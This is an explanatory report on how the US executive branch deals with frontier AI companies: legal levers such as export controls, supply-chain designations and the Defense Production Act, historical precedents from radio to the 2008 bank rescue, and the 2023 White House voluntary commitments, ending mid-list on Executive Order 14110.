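# The US executive branch and frontier AI companies: how they deal with each other, and who should direct AI development

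## The companies, the officials and the government's powers over them

A few private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the United States. The executive branch, meaning the President, the White House staff and the federal departments and agencies, buys those systems and tests some of them before their public release. In June 2026 the executive branch ordered one company to cut off foreign access to two of them. Congress has passed no general law on who may build or release such a system. Officials therefore rely on statutes written for other purposes, such as controlling exports or supplying the Korean War, and on requests that a company is free to refuse.

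This leaves open who decides what companies build, what they release and how others use it, and who answers for those decisions. A President answers to voters, Congress and the courts, while a chief executive answers mainly to a board and investors. In each dispute, the two sides have disagreed partly about the technical facts and partly about which of them had the right to judge those facts.

### The companies and why the government needs them

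A frontier AI company, or lab, trains the most capable general-purpose models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of data and can then write, reason, produce software and carry out tasks in many fields. The main American ones are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. This list has no legal force, and the government's own category covers models rather than firms. Under *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability.

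The government owns none of these models, which is a major difference from nuclear weapons. In the Second World War it paid for the atomic bomb, owned the plants and directed the scientists. Companies built frontier AI mainly with private money and their own staff. Anthropic raised $30 billion in a single funding round in early 2026, according to *The Cost of Conscience* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. *What Happens When Private AI Becomes National Infrastructure?* (2026), an opinion piece from Built In, says the models have a "dual identity" because shareholders finance them and intellectual property law protects them, while military planners and intelligence analysts increasingly use them.

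The government has to buy frontier AI, which it once would have made itself. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, Claude was the only large language model that the Pentagon could use in classified settings in February 2026. That gave Anthropic bargaining power, but the advantage may not last. By the end of that month, other leading labs had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI for classified work too, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. The government depends on the leading labs as a group more than on any one of them. Export officials, in turn, can interfere with the companies' employment of foreign researchers and their sales to customers abroad.

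### The offices and what they want

President Trump set out the White House's aims for AI in the opening section of Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026. He credits American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to his refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation", and adds that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". The White House staff who handle AI include the President's science adviser and the National Cyber Director.

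The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides who may export sensitive technology. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models by agreement with the companies. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and the new name fits a wider change in policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent move away from AI safety, such as building human values into models, and towards security against threats such as cyberattacks.

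The Pentagon, which also uses the name Department of War, wants capable models without suppliers' conditions on their use. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department 180 days to make all its AI contracts permit "any lawful use." The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, examines what models could do in an attack or a defense. The Director of National Intelligence works with companies on data center security and, since October 2026, has also chaired a federal AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force.

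Trump gave the Treasury Department the lead in forming a clearinghouse where government and industry find software flaws and organize repairs. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks. It is also supposed to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

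China matters to most of these offices. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, a Hudson Institute report, Fried explains the limits on foreign access as an extension of Washington's older policy of denying China advanced chips. One worry is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. In *License to model* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer sees two aims, unrestricted use of AI by the US government and less access to the best models for people abroad. The second aim reduces the companies' sales, which conflicts with the White House's wish for a fast-growing industry.

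### The government's means, from the weakest to the strongest

| Means | Legal basis | Who can use it | Court review | Can a later President undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | None needed | Any official | Only if pressure becomes unlawful coercion | Nothing to undo |
| Voluntary commitment | None | The White House or an agency asks; the company promises | Little for a court to enforce | Yes, by dropping the request |
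| Purchase contract | Federal procurement law | Any agency with funds | Yes, as a contract dispute | Yes, though ending a contract early can cost money |
| Testing agreement | An agency's general power to make research agreements | Mainly CAISI | Rarely needed, since the company consents | Yes |
| Executive order | The Constitution or a statute | The President | Yes, if it exceeds that authority | Yes, by signing another |
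| Export license requirement | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Commerce | Narrow: the Act excludes most ordinary challenges to agency decisions | Yes |
| Supply-chain risk designation | Procurement statutes, chiefly 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Secretary of Defense | Yes, within limits | Yes |
| Defense Production Act order | Defense Production Act of 1950 | The President and agencies acting for him | Yes | Yes |
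| Ownership | Existing law for some equity stakes; a new statute for a takeover | The President, with Congress for a takeover | Yes, including over compensation | Only by selling or handing back control |

Companies can also influence officials through conversation. Trump was due to sign a broader version of his June order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he had by then taken calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from industry leaders. A voluntary commitment is firmer than a conversation because the company makes its promise in public, but no statute or contract requires the company to keep it.

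A purchase contract binds both sides, but only over what the government buys. In July 2025 the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance in such a contract. A testing agreement gives officials information. NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for access to major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they did not cover every frontier company or require anyone to publish the results.

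An executive order is a written instruction from the President to federal agencies. It needs authority from a statute or the Constitution, and a later President can revoke it. President Biden's order of October 2023 required AI companies to report on their training runs and safety tests, which it could do only because he invoked the Defense Production Act. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His own order of June 2026 is less demanding. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The text in the Federal Register describes a "voluntary framework" and rules out using that section to create mandatory licensing, which contradicts Fried's claim that the order requires companies to give this access.

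Export controls can bind a company within hours. Commerce normally uses a general rule to change its list of items that need an export license, but it can also send an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for a named item, with immediate effect. Under the same regulations, a company that shares controlled technology with a foreign employee in its California office is exporting it to the employee's own country. Commerce had already used is-informed letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. In June 2026 it applied export controls to access to an AI model for the first time, in a letter to Anthropic. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal theory plausible but incomplete. The law fits a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, better than it fits remote use of a model over the internet, because export controls have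 not traditionally reached foreign customers of online software. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to those customers.

A supply-chain risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, and it can bar that supplier from defense work. The *Legal Analysis of the February 27, 2026 Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the statute's definition of the risk, which is that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. Hegseth applied the designation to Anthropic in February 2026, the first time an American company had received one. The first court rulings on it conflicted. Commentators disagree about which law he used. The law firm Jones Walker names 10 U.S.C. § 3252, while Fried names the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.

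The Defense Production Act is a 1950 law that lets the President direct parts of private industry for national defense. Title I lets the government move its orders to the front of the queue, which agencies do regularly. It also gives the President a much larger power, to make a company accept a contract or to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he chooses. Presidents have barely used allocation since the Korean War. To control how a material reaches the civilian market, the President must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production, and Title VII lets the President demand information, a power Biden used.

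How far Title I reaches into AI is uncertain. By default, a company may reject an order for something it does not supply, so the answer depends largely on whether a model without its safety limits counts as the same product or a new one. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favors the government if officials want only different contract terms, but much less so if they want a company to retrain its model. He adds that the threat of using Title I can work without a court ruling. Refusing an order can bring criminal penalties, which few executives would want to risk.

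The Act may also lapse. Most of its powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, but Congress extended them to 11 December in a stopgap spending law (Congressional Record, 2026). During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, according to *Defense Production Act Lapse*, by the law firm Haynes Boone. A House bill would renew the powers until 2031 but limit the Title I priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April.

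Ownership is the government's strongest means of control over the companies, and the one for which it has the least legal authority. The original Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A full takeover today would almost certainly need a new statute, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Smaller steps, such as buying shares, are easier.

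Lawyers disagree about how much control these powers give the government. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) rated the Defense Production Act, the export regulations and the President's emergency economic powers as particularly promising, but concluded that a full licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation. But according to a May 2026 article in Lawfare, courts would probably reject the emergency powers as a basis for compulsory review of models, and the Defense Production Act was unlikely to be a stable basis. Weeks later the administration instead used export law to halt a release, without a published standard for when a release should be halted.

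### An invented case

Suppose a company called Northfield plans to release a model in three weeks. NSA analysts believe the model could help an attacker shut down water utilities. Northfield's engineers have seen the same evidence and think the danger is small.

Officials would start by calling Northfield and asking it to wait. If it agreed, the matter could end that afternoon. If Northfield had once promised publicly to hold back dangerous models, officials could remind it of the promise but not enforce it. The Pentagon could demand changes to the version it buys, or stop buying, but the public version would still go out. A testing agreement would let CAISI check who is right about the water utilities, and the results might persuade Northfield, but CAISI could not block the release.

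The President could order federal agencies not to use the model, but he would need a statute to order Northfield itself to wait. He does not claim one in his June 2026 order.

Commerce could send an is-informed letter the same day. If Northfield could not tell foreign users from American ones, it would have to withhold the model from everyone. If it could check citizenship, it might release it in the United States, where an American attacker could still use it. A supply-chain risk designation would remove the model from defense work but leave it on sale to the public. It would also fit poorly, because nobody suspects an adversary of tampering with Northfield's product.

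The government could use the Defense Production Act to force Northfield to hand over its test results. Using it to stop the release would be harder, because Congress designed the Act mainly to get things made and delivered. Government lawyers might argue that the power to allocate a service includes the power to withhold it from civilian customers. Northfield would probably ask a court within days to block the order.

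If officials took over Northfield, they could make the decision themselves and would have to answer for it if the analysts proved wrong. But Congress would have to pass a law first, which seems unlikely within three weeks.

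## Earlier American disputes over who runs a new technology

American officials argued with companies over radio, atomic energy and encryption long before they argued over AI. This section also covers government interventions in steel mills and banks. Neither was a new technology at the time, but the steel case still limits what a President can take without Congress, and the bank case shows how much pressure officials can put behind an agreement they call voluntary.

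### Radio, 1919

By 1912 the only important company operating radio stations in the United States was a subsidiary of the British Marconi company, according to *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963). The Navy depended on radio to reach its ships and distrusted a foreign owner. In a March 1917 letter to President Woodrow Wilson, Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels urged the government to buy radio stations and run them in peace as well as war (Daniels, 1917).

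The Navy took control of every radio station when the United States entered the First World War, and used the war to buy nearly all the coastal ones. Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels then asked Congress to make the arrangement permanent. His officials argued that the country needed a practical government monopoly to carry out international agreements and to protect official messages from interference, according to a contemporary press report, *Radio Control By Government Urged in Bill*. At the hearings in December 1918, a Pennsylvania congressman rebuked Daniels for buying the stations "without the consent of Congress". The Republicans, who favored private industry, had just won both chambers, and in January 1919 the House committee unanimously set the bill aside.

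By then the Navy had a more urgent worry, a possible sale of radio equipment to Marconi. General Electric had developed the Alexanderson alternator, the best long-distance transmitter available, and Marconi was offering about $4 million for 24. Lieutenant Commander Stanford Hooper, who ran the Navy's radio division, thought the sale would give Britain control of world communications. On 8 April 1919 he and Rear Admiral William Bullard, the new director of naval communications, met General Electric's president and four colleagues at the company's New York offices.

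Navy officers had earlier claimed a right to veto commercial sales of the alternator, but Bullard appealed to the executives as patriotic Americans not to sell to Marconi. Owen Young, a vice-president, replied that the company had spent heavily on the machine and had no other large customer. Over lunch Bullard took Young aside and told him, as a "state secret", that President Wilson had personally asked for the sale to be stopped.

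Wilson may not have asked for anything that specific. In *The Continuous Wave*, the historian Aitken (1985) found that three days earlier Bullard had described the President's message as a vague instruction to look into radio, which made sense to him only after Hooper explained the alternator sale. Howeth, a retired Navy captain, thinks Bullard did have presidential instructions, possibly secret ones. Aitken relies heavily on Hooper's later recollections, but Bullard wrote that he first officially learned of the sale after returning to Washington.

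Hooper proposed a new American company that would buy the alternators and run an international radio service, backed by the Navy's patents and political support. General Electric ended its talks with Marconi. Its lawyers and the Navy's then drafted a contract that would have given the new company permanent radio frequencies, limited foreign shareholders to 20 percent of the votes, and let the Navy block sales of long-distance equipment to foreigners. Early drafts also promised a monopoly, but General Electric removed those promises, which were likely to cause trouble in Congress. Franklin Roosevelt, who was running the Navy Department while Daniels was in Europe, struck out a statement that the company had acted at the government's suggestion.

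Roosevelt was ready to sign before Daniels came home, but Hooper cabled his own superior, who told Daniels, and Daniels ordered everyone to wait. When Daniels returned, he objected to the appearance of monopoly and said he would consult the cabinet and Congress first, and he never signed. According to Aitken, he also doubted that he had the authority to sign, but Howeth reports that he thought he had full authority.

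General Electric went ahead without a contract. It bought out Marconi's British shareholders, who sold partly because they feared Congress would ban foreign ownership. In October 1919 it set up the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). RCA's articles of incorporation required American directors and kept the 20 percent limit on foreign votes. Its board invited the government to send a naval officer to its meetings, and Wilson approved Bullard.

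The Navy had helped create RCA, an American radio company, but had little control over it. General Electric equipped a Marconi station in Wales with an alternator by 1921, and the technology soon reached Poland, Sweden and Japan. RCA refused to sell vacuum tubes to competing operators. Hooper protested to Young in December 1920, but the Navy had no signed contract to enforce. Congress eventually ordered the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the industry.

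The Navy, like today's export officials, feared that a foreign power would get the best American technology from a private firm. But it had a stronger technical position than any agency now has in AI, because it had run the country's radio stations for two years and owned patents that could help keep competitors out. It was also trying to stop the sale of two dozen large machines to one buyer, which is much easier than controlling a model with customers all over the world.

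### Atomic energy, 1945 to 1954

The government already owned the atomic bomb, so the first dispute was over which part of the government should control it. According to the Department of Energy, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and had spent $2.2 billion by the end of the war. Private firms and universities did much of the work as contractors.

In October 1945 President Truman backed the May-Johnson bill, which the Army had helped to draft. General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the Manhattan Project, testified for it with the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant. They argued that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic power, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the website Atomic Archive. Several of the project's most famous physicists, including Enrico Fermi and, with misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer, found the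 bill acceptable. Many of their colleagues in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, objected that it kept research under military control, and they wanted to exchange scientific information freely again now that the war was over, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, a weapons plant at Oak Ridge.

The scientists owned none of the technology and had no formal say, but they organized and lobbied. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* credits their movement in particular with arguing that the bill gave the military too much power. Truman withdrew his support for the bill. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute that gave control to a civilian commission. Groves opposed the substitute as too weak on security. Truman signed a revised version of McMahon's bill in August 1946.

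In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress created an unusually strict government monopoly. The new Atomic Energy Commission had five civilian members, whom the President appointed with the Senate's consent. It owned all fissionable material, meaning plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else that could sustain a powerful chain reaction. It also owned every plant that could make enough of this material for a bomb. Anyone who already held some had to give up title to it in return for just compensation. Private companies could produce the material only in small research facilities or under contract to the commission.

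The armed forces kept a formal way to object to the commission's decisions. Officers from the War and Navy Departments sat on a Military Liaison Committee, which the commission had to keep fully informed about military uses. If the committee thought a decision harmed national defense, it could appeal to the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy. If either Secretary agreed, he could take the objection to the President, whose decision was final.

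The commission owned the plants and laboratories, but the Act let it hire contractors to run them. Contractors had to accept frequent inspections, follow the commission's safety and security rules, and get permission before subcontracting the work. The University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, for example, and General Electric ran the plutonium works at Hanford. Government officials decided what to build and relied on the contractors for much of the expertise.

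Congress wrote in the opening section of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 that nobody could yet judge the civilian effects of atomic energy, and that it expected to revise the law. In 1954 it revised the law to let private companies build and own nuclear power reactors under federal licenses. The government still owned all the nuclear fuel until 1964.

Unlike the original, a "Manhattan Project" for AI would start with private investors already owning the leading labs. Atomic energy was also easier to monopolize. In 1946 it had almost no commercial market, and the government could guard every plant that produced the material for a bomb. A company's AI model may already have paying customers in every industry, and it is a file that somebody could copy in hours.

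### Steel, 1952

During the Korean War, Truman tried to take control of an industry that the government had not built. The steel companies and the United Steelworkers could not agree on wages, and a federal wage board had failed to settle the dispute. The union called a strike for one minute past midnight on 9 April 1952. A few hours before it was due to begin, Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills as managers for the United States.

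Truman had other options. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, he could have sought an order sending the workers back for 80 days, but Congress had passed that law over his veto and unions hated it, as Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* explains. The Defense Production Act then let him requisition property under certain conditions, but the government admitted it had not met them and called the procedure "much too cumbersome". Truman relied instead on his general powers as President and commander in chief. He reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, and Congress did nothing.

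The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A government lawyer told the district judge that courts had no power to control the President in an emergency, according to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The judge ruled for the companies, and on 2 June the Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three, according to Annenberg Classroom.

In the Court's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Hugo Black reasoned that the President's power had to come from a statute or the Constitution. He found that no statute authorized the seizure, and that the power to command the armed forces did not include taking private property to keep factories open, which was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers". He noted that Congress had considered authorizing such seizures in 1947 and had voted against it. The three dissenters thought Truman could act to keep steel flowing to defense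 programs that Congress had approved, at least until Congress decided what to do.

Judges and lawyers now rely more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who had been Franklin Roosevelt's Attorney General. Jackson agreed with the result but thought that a President's power depends on what Congress has done. He described three situations:

1. **Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication.** The President then has his own powers plus all that Congress can delegate. A court will presume that the action is valid, and a challenger has to prove otherwise.
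2. **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** The President can rely only on his own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where he and Congress may share authority. The result is likely to depend on events more than on abstract legal theory, and a passive Congress may in practice invite the President to act.
3. **The action conflicts with what Congress wants, expressly or by implication.** The President's power is then "at its lowest ebb". He can win only if the Constitution gives him control of the subject and denies it to Congress.

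Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group. The government admitted it had no authorization from Congress, and Congress had not left the subject open, since it had already set other procedures for obtaining property and supplies. But he did not think judges could protect Congress from its own inaction, and wrote that "only Congress itself can prevent power from slipping through its fingers."

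The mills went back to their owners, and the workers struck for more than seven weeks.

An AI company that challenged a presidential order would probably begin with Jackson's categories. If the order cited an export statute, the two sides would argue over whether the statute covered a model, because the President's power would depend on the answer. If a President seized a lab without citing a statute, he would be in much the same position as Truman, but without the requisition power that Truman had and chose not to use, because it has since expired.

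Taking over an AI lab would pose a different practical problem, though. Truman wanted the mills to go on making the same steel under the same managers, and nobody thought the steel was dangerous. A President who took over an AI lab would probably want to change what it built or released, and would need the cooperation of researchers who could resign and work elsewhere.

### Encryption, 1993 to 2016

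Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. By the early 1990s companies could build strong encryption into ordinary products, and the police feared losing the ability to tap phones. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced a compromise called the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, and investigators with legal authority to tap a phone could obtain both halves.

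Companies did not have to use the Clipper chip. Officials hoped to create a market by buying devices that contained it, and AT&T agreed to make one. Civil liberties groups and much of the industry objected, partly because the NSA kept the encryption method secret. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could disable the police access and still use the encryption. Few people bought the devices, and the government abandoned the chip within a few years. Also in 1994, Congress required telephone companies to keep their networks open to wiretaps, but not to decrypt messages when they did not hold the keys.

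The argument returned after Apple and other companies began to encrypt phones and messages in ways that even they could not undo. The Obama administration considered asking Congress to force companies to build in "backdoors" for investigators, but dropped the idea in 2015, as the Lincoln Daily News reported, and officials had to rely on persuasion instead.

On 8 January 2016 administration officials went to San Jose, California, to make their case. The President's chief of staff, Denis McDonough, led the group, which included the Attorney General, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the heads of the FBI, the NSA and national intelligence. They met Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and representatives of Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and other companies. The government did not invite journalists, according to NPR (2016).

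The Intercept obtained the officials' briefing paper and made it public in *White House Raises Encryption Threat in Silicon Valley Summit* (2016). In the paper, the White House asked whether the two sides could agree on "high-level principles", which technologies might make it harder for terrorists to use the internet, and what drawbacks those technologies might have. The paper also offered the companies classified briefings, and it made no demands. Much of it concerned online propaganda by the Islamic State group. A technology reporter told PBS, in *Why the White House is seeking Silicon Valley's help*, that encryption came up in the two-hour discussion but was not its main subject.

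The Intercept's *Apple's Tim Cook Lashes Out at White House Officials for Being Wishy-Washy* (2016) reported the best-known exchange, relying on two people briefed on the meeting. Cook reportedly told the officials that the White House should publicly say "no backdoors". Attorney General Loretta Lynch answered that the government had to balance privacy against national security. Neither side seems to have changed its position.

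Five weeks later the government tried to force Apple to help. The FBI had the work iPhone of one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. His employer, the county government, owned the phone and had agreed to a search. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. On 16 February a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would switch off this protection and let the FBI try passcodes quickly. She acted under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their work.

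Cook refused in an open letter. He argued that the software could unlock other phones too, and that a court with the power to order it could order much else. The FBI replied that it wanted access to one phone, under a judge's supervision. Two weeks later another magistrate judge, in New York, rejected a similar request in a drug case, partly because Congress had considered imposing such duties on companies and had not done so. The day before the main hearing in California, the government announced that an outside party might be able to open the phone. The hearing was never held, and the government dropped the case a week later.

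Apple therefore kept control over the design of its phones, but no higher court had ruled that it was entitled to, and Congress had not settled the matter either.

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's contract terms in 2026 resembles Apple's in that both companies refused to remove a safeguard at the government's request. But Anthropic was arguing over the terms of a sale, whereas Apple had sold the phone years before to a buyer unconnected with the FBI, and the government wanted the company to create a new product. The difference between the technologies matters more for policy. Any competent programmer can build strong encryption from published mathematics, so banning it from American phones would have left it available to determined criminals. Far fewer organizations can train a frontier model, so rules for those few would cover much more of the technology.

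### Banks, October 2008

In 2007, before the worst of the financial crisis, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson encouraged Citigroup, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase to pool more than $75 billion in a fund meant to reduce the danger from investments they held off their balance sheets. A discussion draft from Brookings (2018) describes this as a use of the Treasury's "convening power", its ability to bring companies together and urge them to act. The banks abandoned the fund before it opened.

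In October 2008 Paulson had much more money and legal authority, because Congress had just passed the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, which gave the Treasury up to $700 billion to buy troubled assets. The Financial Stability Oversight Board's minutes of 13 October record that Paulson expected to make the formal finding he needed to buy bank shares under the Act. That afternoon he summoned the chief executives of nine large banks to the Treasury. The heads of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervised banks and insured their deposits, sat with him.

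Officials had prepared "CEO Talking Points" for Paulson, which the advocacy group Judicial Watch later obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. If a bank did not want public capital, Paulson was to warn its chief executive that "your regulator will require it in any circumstance". CNNMoney's *Treasury pressed banks to take bailout* (2009) quotes another line, that opting out was not "tenable" because it would leave a bank "vulnerable and exposed". The government planned to announce the program the next day with nine banks as its first participants. All nine chief executives signed the day they met Paulson, for a total of $125 billion.

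The next morning the Treasury, Federal Reserve and FDIC (2008) announced a "voluntary capital purchase program". Paulson (2008) said nine institutions had "agreed" to take part. Both descriptions were formally correct, since each bank had signed an agreement and no official had issued an order.

The agreement was coercive because a bank could not refuse and carry on as before. Its regulator would demand the capital anyway, perhaps on worse terms. Investors would learn that eight of its rivals had government money and it did not, in a month when customers were pulling money out of banks that looked weak. The chief executives also had only a few hours to consult their boards or challenge the threat in court.

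Judicial Watch concludes that the banks had no choice, which is fair for the strongest of them, such as Wells Fargo, whose chairman objected at the meeting. "Voluntary" was closer to the truth for others, because some of the nine badly needed capital and the terms were generous. Officials also had a reason to include healthy banks, since any bank that took the money would otherwise have looked close to failure. The warning about being "vulnerable and exposed" can be read as an honest forecast of how markets would react. The line about regulators is harder to read as a forecast, because the regulators were in the room and could make it come true.

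No agency supervises AI companies as closely as the Federal Reserve supervises banks. Bank examiners can inspect a bank's books and order it to raise capital, and banks depend on public deposit insurance to survive. But an AI company may hold government contracts and need export licenses. If officials who control either ask the company for a voluntary promise, its executives have to consider how a refusal might affect those contracts or licenses, even if nobody mentions them.

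### Expertise, money and Congress

| Case | Who held the expertise | Who paid | Had Congress legislated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | General Electric and the Navy | General Electric for the alternator; the Navy for most coastal stations | No, a House committee had rejected the Navy's bill |
| Atomic energy | Scientists and contractors who worked for the government | Taxpayers | Yes, in 1946 and 1954 |
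| Steel | The steel companies | The companies' investors | Yes, but it had chosen other remedies |
| Encryption | Companies, independent researchers and the NSA | Mostly the companies | For telephone wiretaps, but not for backdoors |
| Banks | The banks and their regulators | Taxpayers, for the new capital | Yes, ten days earlier |

The executive branch got firm control, or the agreement it wanted, only in atomic energy and banking. In both cases Congress had passed a law for the purpose and taxpayers had provided the money. Five cases are too few to show whether the law or the money mattered more, but the steel seizure suggests that an emergency gives the executive branch much weaker control than a statute does. Truman took possession of the mills during a war, with a deadline approaching, and lost them within two months.

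Expertise had a less consistent effect. The Navy knew radio as well as almost anyone but still could not make RCA sell vacuum tubes to its rivals. Steelmakers knew far more than Sawyer about running a mill, but that had little to do with why they won. Technical knowledge mattered most in the encryption disputes. An outside researcher exposed the weakness in the government's chip, and the FBI needed Apple's engineers until it found someone else who could open the phone.

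Frontier AI is closest to the encryption case on all three points. The companies have most of the expertise, private investors have paid for most of the work, and Congress has passed no general law. The government can hire outside specialists to test a model or break into one, as the FBI hired specialists to break into an iPhone. But if it needs a replacement for a model, for now only another frontier lab can build one.

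## The 2023 White House meetings and voluntary commitments

President Biden had no general AI law to enforce when ChatGPT became popular in early 2023, so his administration started by talking to AI companies. On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met four chief executives at the White House: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and Sundar Pichai of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. The Secretary of Commerce, the national security adviser and seven other senior officials joined her, and Biden attended briefly.

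According to the White House (2023), the group discussed how open the companies should be about their systems, and how to evaluate them and secure them against malicious actors. The executives promised only to keep "engaging with the Administration". In her *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs* (2023), Harris told the companies that they had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety of their products. The legal responsibility was to obey existing laws. She mentioned new regulation and legislation only as measures she and Biden might support.

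Officials then held a second meeting on cybersecurity at the companies' request. In June, Biden met AI researchers in San Francisco. On 21 July, eleven weeks after the first meeting, he brought seven companies to the White House to announce eight voluntary commitments. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection, a chatbot start-up.

### The eight commitments

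In the full text, published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), any commitment that mentions particular models covers only those "more powerful than the current industry frontier". That excluded GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model already available. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), therefore read the promises as applying to the next generation of models. These commitments also would not have covered a new model that only matched its rivals.

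The first commitment was to "red-team" new models, which means having testers behave like attackers or careless users in order to find dangerous abilities and flaws. The companies agreed to bring in independent experts and to pay attention to five areas:

- help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- hacking
- the use of tools, including control of physical systems
- a model's ability to copy itself
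- societal harms such as discrimination

An outsider could check whether a company had published any test results, but the companies set no minimum amount of testing and named no result that would stop a release. The White House fact sheet, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), states that testing happens before release. In the commitment itself, however, the companies promised a testing regime "for all major public releases" without stating when they would test.

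The companies' second commitment was to "work toward" sharing information about risks with one another and with governments. Each company had to set up or join a forum for developing safety standards, which was easy to verify, but nobody outside the forum could tell whether its members exchanged anything useful there.

The third was to protect model weights, the billions of numbers that a company adjusts during training. They are the most valuable part of the system, because anyone who copies them can run the model on other computers without paying for the training, and can try to remove its safeguards. The companies promised to store unreleased weights securely, limit access to employees who needed it, and run a program to detect insider threats. Outsiders can check very little of this, partly because publishing the details of a company's defenses would help a thief. The promise covered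 only "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so a company could still publish its own.

The fourth commitment, to reward people who report flaws, was easier to check because a company has to publish the rules of a bounty program for anyone to use it. However, the companies could choose which flaws to pay for.

Under the fifth commitment, the companies agreed to mark AI-generated audio and images, either with a watermark or with attached data about their origin, and to offer a tool for recognizing content from their own systems. Researchers can test whether such marks exist and how easy they are to remove. The commitment did not cover text. It applied only to systems introduced after a company had developed its watermark, and set no deadline for developing one.

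Only the sixth commitment directly required publication. For each significant new model in scope, the company would report its abilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, effects on risks such as bias, and safety test results. Readers could check a report against this list, although companies could leave out dangerous-capability results they thought it irresponsible to disclose.

The last two commitments were too vague to check usefully. The companies agreed to prioritize research on societal risks, which included "empowering trust and safety teams" and "protecting children". They also agreed to develop AI that would help with problems such as climate change and cancer, and to support education about the technology. Almost any company could point to something it had done to meet these commitments that it would probably have done anyway.

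Eight more companies signed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Most of them were not competing to build the world's most powerful model, so the July scope would have left them with few duties. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September version, instead applied the model commitments to any model more powerful than the signing company's own current best. It was looser in other respects, since companies would test for the listed dangers only "where relevant" to the model and in ways consistent with their contracts and with privacy law. On 26 July 2024, the White House announced that Apple had become the sixteenth company to sign.

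### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, "went further" than the voluntary commitments (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025) because its reporting requirement was mandatory. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). These are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons.

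Each company had to report:

- its current and planned training of such models, and how it protected the training process
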